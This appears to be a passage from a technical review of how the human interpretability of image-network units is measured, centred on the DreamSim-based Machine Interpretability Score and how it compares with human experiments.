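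Görgün and colleagues found larger MACO images easier to read than smaller ones, although the larger images had a much lower CLIP score. This is also slight evidence against a close relationship between recognition scores and usefulness to people.

Existing material could provide a better answer. Fel and colleagues showed participants 171 different sets of four images, one set for each combination of class, network and type of visualisation. About 43 people saw each set. Researchers could run several verifiers on these images and compare the results with people's accuracy, after subtracting the control group's accuracy on the same questions. This would give 171 data points instead of four.

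### The Machine Interpretability Score

Human experiments are slow and expensive. An earlier comparison of nine networks cost more than $12,000 and covered only 767 units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants in Borowski and colleagues' task with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

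Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images for a unit's strong and weak responses, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new photographs. The program calculates $s(q,E)$, the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, and converts the four averages into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The only parameter fitted to human answers is $\alpha$, which Zimmermann and colleagues give as 0.16. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce a score above about 0.65. The published scores go up to 0.99, so the program presumably divides by $\alpha$ instead.

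The score predicts human performance well. Across the 767 units, its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80, close to 0.82, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data. The researchers then ran an experiment with 236 people on previously untested units with very high and very low scores. The high-scoring units were much easier for people.

A high score means a unit is easy to predict, not that it matters to the classification. Across 835 networks, more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. In a ResNet-50, the average score rose sharply in the first epoch of training, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that early in training many units respond to simple things such as colours, which people find easy to understand.

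### A trained judge again

Like a verifier, DreamSim is a trained model used in place of people, and the choice of model affects the results. With LPIPS, an older similarity measure, the correlation for individual units fell to about 0.5, but both measures gave correlations of 0.98 for averages over whole networks. A measure that works poorly for individual units can therefore look excellent when researchers compare only averages, as they usually do with verifiers.

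The score avoids one weakness of the verifier test. The right answer in each task depends on how the inverted network responds to real photographs, so images that look like a volcano but reveal nothing about the unit should not raise the score. The score also needs no class labels and works for hidden units.

The evidence for it comes mostly from photographs used as references, though, and photographs contain no patterns added by an optimiser. For synthetic references, Zimmermann and colleagues report only a correlation between averages for whole networks (0.95), and that kind of comparison failed to separate DreamSim from LPIPS. DreamSim builds on several networks, including some with CLIP-style training, and may respond to some of the same patterns as a verifier, even when people can't see them. Testing people and DreamSim on the same synthetic references, unit by unit, would show how often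 this happens.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that researchers may optimise for the score and produce networks that do well on it but remain hard for people to understand. They also hope for a version of the score that networks could be trained to optimise directly. DreamSim would then be part of the optimisation, like the networks that Nguyen and colleagues included when they evolved fooling images, and its scores would no longer be independent evidence.
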